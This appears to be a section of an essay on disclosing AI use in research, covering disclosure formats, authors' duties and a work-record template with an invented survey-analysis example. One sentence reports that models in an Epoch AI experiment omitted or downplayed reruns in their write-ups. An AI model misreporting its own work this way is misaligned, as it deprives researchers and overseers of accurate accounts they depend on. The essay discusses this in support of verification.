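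Glynn, whom Bradford quotes in *The Scientist*, thinks publishers should stop exempting "light editing" from AI disclosure rules because nobody knows where it ends. If everyone had to declare it, disclosing would carry less stigma. But nearly every paper might then include the same sentence about language editing, making it harder to find the few where an AI chose the method.

### AI-assisted and human-directed

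Most disclosure rules require researchers to report what the AI did. To judge how far to trust a paper, readers also need to know who made the decisions.

Work is AI-assisted if it contains AI output, and human-directed if people chose the question, the method and the claims. A paper can be both. For Schwartz's physics paper, for example, Claude did the calculations and wrote the drafts, but Schwartz chose the problem and decided which results to keep.

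Work can also involve a lot of human labour and little human direction. Suppose a biologist asks ChatGPT for an experiment, accepts its first suggestion and spends three months carrying it out by hand. She does almost all the work, but the AI proposed both the question and the method. The share of text or labour that came from people would not show this, much as the count of new sentences in the climate assessment did not show who had written them.

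A single label for the whole paper doesn't work either, because who decided and who did the work can change from stage to stage. In the vote-by-mail paper, Hall chose the question, but Claude carried over the outdated rule for California. In a table of who decided each point, the cell for that rule would have been empty, which would have been a good reason to check it.

*AutoResearch AI* (2026) has a scale of AI autonomy that similarly separates control of the workflow, execution of the tasks, and authority to validate the results. At its "human-verified, AI-executed" level, an AI does substantial parts of the research but people decide whether to accept its work. *ZGCM-1* (2026) goes further and defines levels for a single stage, running and monitoring experiments.

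Such scales are useful for describing systems, but the numbers are confusing in a disclosure. "Level 2" means human-verified AI execution in *AutoResearch AI*, while in *ZGCM-1* it means an AI launches experiments from fixed templates and reacts to problems by fixed rules. On a scale Google DeepMind has proposed for mathematics, Level 2 refers to how new the result is. A sentence such as "the agent ran the experiments and Maria approved the plan" would be clearer.

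### Three formats for reporting contributions

GAIDeT, the Generative AI Delegation Taxonomy, is a checklist on which authors tick the research tasks they handed to an AI. An online form turns the ticked boxes into a declaration. *GAIDeT*, a Leiden Madtrics blog post by the taxonomy's designers, explains that authors give the stage of research, the AI's role, how they used the output, and the version of the tool. This is a clear improvement on "We used ChatGPT to improve clarity", which the designers quote as an example of a vague statement.

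The form is weakest at recording oversight. Its standard wording, as preserved in CUNY AI Lab's *AI Use Disclosure*, includes the statement that the tasks "were performed under full human supervision", even when the author has selected no tasks. Unless the author edits it, the statement is the same whether they checked every line or none. The designers acknowledge that GAIDeT cannot guarantee verification. *Why AI transparency is not enough*, a reply on the same blog, Leiden Madtrics, disputes their broader claim that transparency about AI makes its use responsible.

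Authors can add their own explanation, which may be the most useful part because it can include details that the checklist does not. *SMARTHEP* (2026), a paper about a training network for physics students, uses GAIDeT to declare proofreading, summarising and adjusting tone with Gemini 3 Pro. It then explains that the authors used a version of the model trained on their own writing to give texts by different people a common style, and that all the contributors reviewed the result.

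*Overlaying Governance* (2026), a computer science paper, separates decisions from execution in its free-form disclosure. The authors write that the technical ideas and experimental designs were their own and that ChatGPT drafted some of the code for generating test data. They then "reviewed, simplified, and re-implemented or directly validated" that code. This is much more informative than most disclosures, but readers can't tell which code was rewritten and which was validated, and those are very different checks.

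In *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, Feng, Trinh and other mathematicians at Google DeepMind (2026) propose rating each result on two separate scales. One describes the AI's part as secondary, collaborative or essentially autonomous. The other rates the result's novelty, from negligible to a landmark breakthrough. Separate ratings help prevent the common mistake of assuming that an open problem solved by an AI alone is a major advance. Several of the open problems that DeepMind's agent, Aletheia, solved by itself turned out to be quite elementary, and the paper rates none of its results as a major advance.

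Their other format is the human–AI interaction card, a short table of who did what in order. The card for a paper on independent sets, a topic in the mathematics of networks, has five steps:

1. People asked about an inequality.
2. Gemini 3 Deep Think gave a fully correct solution.
3. People asked for a harder extension.
4. Aletheia produced an outline with the crucial ideas.
5. People worked out the details and found simpler proofs.

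A reader learns more from these five lines than from the label "human–AI collaboration". The card also links to the raw prompts and outputs. Feng and colleagues suggest that when AI input is essential, authors should publish at least the prompts and outputs that contain the main new insights.

The card for another paper, on structure constants called eigenweights, shows why a single label can mislead. DeepMind classes the result as essentially autonomous, and an AI did all the mathematics. But people chose the problem and, after each success, asked about the next family of cases.

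| Format | What it records | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| GAIDeT | Tasks given to AI, stage by stage, and the tool | Who made each decision, and how anyone checked the output |
| DeepMind's two scales | The AI's overall part, and how new the result is | Differences between stages, and any checking |
| Interaction card | The order of requests and contributions, with links to prompts | Who confirmed that a "fully correct" solution was correct, and how |

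Feng and colleagues say that their interactions were clean enough to fit on a card, but that others may not be. A proof that takes three requests fits easily, but an agent that cleans a dataset may make hundreds of small choices, and researchers would have to pick which ones to list.

### Three duties for authors who use research agents

*Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents* (Resnik, Hosseini and Pennock, 2026) argues that agents cannot be authors because nobody can hold them morally responsible. The people who use them therefore have three duties.

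Researchers should oversee the agent throughout a project and treat it like a graduate student who will make mistakes and need criticism. Resnik and colleagues accept that this takes work and may seem to defeat the purpose of an autonomous tool, but they think efficiency should not come before rigour and accountability.

Authors should disclose exactly what the agent contributed, such as whether it designed the experiments or only ran them, along with its name, model, version and training data. Most users can't supply the training data because the companies that make the leading models don't publish it in full. Resnik and colleagues want the disclosure to be prominent and in plain language.

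After publication, authors should answer for the work by responding to questions, sharing data and code, correcting errors, and dealing with any allegations of misconduct. In the United States, researchers can be found to have committed misconduct if they acted recklessly, even without proof of intent. Resnik and colleagues argue that using AI to do research without reviewing its output would count as reckless.

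The comparison with a graduate student helps with oversight but less with answering questions later. A student can usually explain two years afterwards why she dropped 30 patients from the sample. The company behind an agent may have withdrawn the model by then, and a newer model's explanation would be a guess, so somebody has to write down the reason at the time.

Resnik and colleagues also consider a project in which the agent did nearly everything and no person contributed enough to qualify as an author. They recommend that people contribute more, preferably from the start, or failing that by auditing the data, proposing another interpretation or reproducing the experiment. This could become a formality that people complete to qualify as authors, but the three tasks would also help find errors, so even a reluctant author might improve the work.

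In *Responsibility is not required for authorship*, the philosopher Neil Levy (2024) agrees that an AI can't answer for a paper but rejects the premise that an author must be able to, pointing out that the sciences don't require this of every author in practice. One option he proposes is to hold authors responsible only for their own intellectual contributions. That is realistic for a paper by a statistician, a surgeon and a geneticist, none of whom could defend all of it. But when an AI agent is involved, some parts may have no human responsible for them. Levy's option would therefore require someone to list the parts and name a person responsible for each.

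### What a work record should contain

A work record is a log the team keeps during the project, mainly for itself and for anyone who later investigates a problem. It can include what the existing formats leave out.

| Field | What to write down |
|---|---|
| Model | Name, version, dates of use, and the tools and files it could reach |
| Instructions and logs | The prompts and the agent's actions, saved where the agent can't edit them |
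| Data and code | Where the raw data are, and which version of the code produced each result |
| Decisions | Who proposed each one, who approved it, and what that person had seen |
| Checks | What someone checked, how, who did it and how long it took |
| Errors found | What was wrong, how it came to light and what changed |
| Rejected outputs | Analyses and drafts that the team discarded, and why |
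| Explanation | Who can explain each part without asking the AI |

Someone who approves a statistical model before seeing any estimates, as at HLER's early gates, can't have chosen it for its result, so it matters what a person had seen when they decided. It also matters whether they had read the code or only the agent's description of it.

Keeping rejected outputs in the log guards against selective reporting. The log should not rely on the agent's summary of them, because the models in Epoch AI's training experiment left their reruns out of the write-ups or played them down.

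The record should include errors even after someone has fixed them. "We found no errors" means little without a description of how the team looked for them, and a team that reports several errors may have been more careful than one that reports none.

### A record for an invented survey analysis

Suppose a sociologist, Okafor, and a doctoral student, Lind, want to know whether people who mostly work from home volunteer more. They have a survey of 2,000 adults and use a research agent, here called Agent A, version 3.2, from 4 to 15 May. They save the prompts and logs on a university server. The main part of their record is a table of decisions.

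| Stage | Who proposed it | Who decided, and what they had seen | Who did the work | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Okafor | Okafor, before opening the data | Okafor | Lind searched for earlier studies |
| Data cleaning | Agent A | Lind, after reading the code | Agent A | Lind compared the lowest and highest value of every variable with the questionnaire (2 hours) |
| Definition of home working | Agent A: at least one day a week | Okafor changed it to more than half of working hours, before seeing results | Agent A | Lind read 40 cases near the cut-off (1 hour) |
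| Statistical model | Agent A offered three | Okafor chose one from a written plan, before seeing results | Agent A | Lind wrote the main regression without AI and got the same estimate (5 hours) |
| Claims | Agent A: home working "increases" volunteering | Okafor changed this to "is associated with", after seeing all results | Okafor | Lind compared every claim with the output (1 hour) |
| Methods section | Okafor | Okafor and Lind, after reading the draft and the code | Agent A | Lind compared the text with the code (1 hour) |

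Three more entries go below the table.

**Errors found.** The survey used the code 99 for people who refused to say how many hours they volunteered each month. Agent A treated this as 99 hours. Forty of the 2,000 people had refused, so the mistake raised the average from 4 hours to 5.9. Lind noticed it because the highest value on the questionnaire was 80.

**Rejected outputs.** Agent A filled in missing incomes with a method that neither Okafor nor Lind could explain. They removed it and left people with missing incomes out of the regression. They also discarded an unrequested analysis by region because some regions had fewer than 20 home workers.

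**Explanation.** Okafor can explain the question, the definition and the claims. Lind can explain the data cleaning and the regression.

How Lind checked the cleaning is worth recording, because "Lind checked the data" would also describe another reasonable method that could easily have failed. If she had read 50 randomly chosen responses instead, she would have had a 36% chance of seeing none of the 40 refusals.

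The explanation entry also affected the analysis. Okafor and Lind dropped the income method because they had nobody to name beside it. That was not necessarily the better statistical choice, since leaving people out can also bias a result. A team with a statistician might have kept the method and checked it.

From this record they can write a disclosure in a few minutes:

> We used Agent A (version 3.2, 4–15 May) to clean the data, write the analysis code and draft the methods section. We chose the question. The agent proposed a definition of home working and three statistical models. Okafor changed the definition and chose the model before seeing any results. Lind checked the range of every variable and corrected an error in which the agent had counted refusals as 99 hours of volunteering. She then wrote the main regression without AI and got the same estimate. We rejected the agent's causal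 wording and its method for filling in missing incomes. The code and an edited log are available with the paper, and we are responsible for all of it.

GAIDeT's standard wording would describe the same project as delegating data cleaning, data analysis and writing to Agent A under full human supervision. That description would be true, but it would give a reader no reason to trust this paper more than one whose authors had never opened the data.

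An author writing the longer statement may be tempted to leave out the error with the refusals for fear that a reviewer will react badly to it, even though finding it is evidence of care. Editors could reduce the temptation by asking every author who used an agent what errors they found and how they looked for them.

### Costs, and what to keep for low-risk work

In the invented project, Lind spends ten hours on timed checks. Filling in the table as she works might add another hour or two. Reconstructing it at the end would take longer and be less reliable, because people forget the defaults they accepted more easily than the decisions they argued about. Workflows with approval gates, such as HLER, can save part of the record automatically, since the person has to respond before the work continues.

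Recording AI use takes time, especially for the people who use AI most. OUP's survey calls one group "frustrated trailblazers". They have gained the most from AI and worry the most about the paperwork of disclosure. They are more common among early-career researchers, who may also be asked to keep a whole team's records. Another group, the "carefree casuals", is less likely to record its AI use and is more common among senior researchers.

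Confidentiality limits what a team can publish, because prompts may contain survey answers, patients' details or a collaborator's unpublished idea. In its guidance, Springer Nature asks authors to disclose their prompts and tells them to keep personal and confidential information out of them. Leaving out such information is good advice for a public chatbot, but a sociologist with a secure university system may have good reason to give it real interviews. She can keep the full log under the same protection as the data, publish an edited version, and let an editor or investigator see the original if a dispute arises. Editing the log takes time, and she may miss a detail that identifies somebody.

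Logs can also grow far beyond what anyone will read. A project with thousands of agents could produce a log a million times longer than its paper, and publishing all of it would look open but help few readers. The table of decisions is the part to write for people. The full log is for searching when a particular number looks wrong, sampling to test the agent's reports, and settling accusations. Resnik and colleagues point out that a documented record supports due process for researchers under investigation, so a log that nobody has opened for years may still help an honest author.

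A detailed record of the prompts still won't let someone repeat the AI's part of the work exactly, because companies update and withdraw models, and one model can give different answers to the same request. Resnik and colleagues suggest giving each agent a tracking identifier, like the ones researchers have, so that others can see whether its papers share a bias. They also ask when an updated agent stops being the same one. A team can avoid much of the reproducibility problem by saving what the agent produced. Lind's colleagues can rerun Agent A's cleaning code in ten years even if Agent A no longer exists, provided she kept the code, the data and the software versions.

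For a simple job, keeping the full record would take more work than it is worth. If an assistant only corrects the English in a finished paper, it is enough to record the tool and its dates of use, the task, and the person who read the result. That person should compare the edited text with the original, because a small change of wording can alter a claim, as when "may have weakened" becomes "has weakened".

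The risk depends on what a mistake could do, and the kind of task is only a rough guide to that. Those three fields are enough for removing duplicate records from a mailing list, but removing duplicate patient records from a trial could change its result, so the team should also keep the code and write down how somebody checked it. Once an AI's output can affect a published number or claim, the record should include who decided to use it and what they had seen before deciding. The remaining fields are worth filling in when an agent has made its own choices, because the team is then most likely to forget, or never to have known, that there was a choice.
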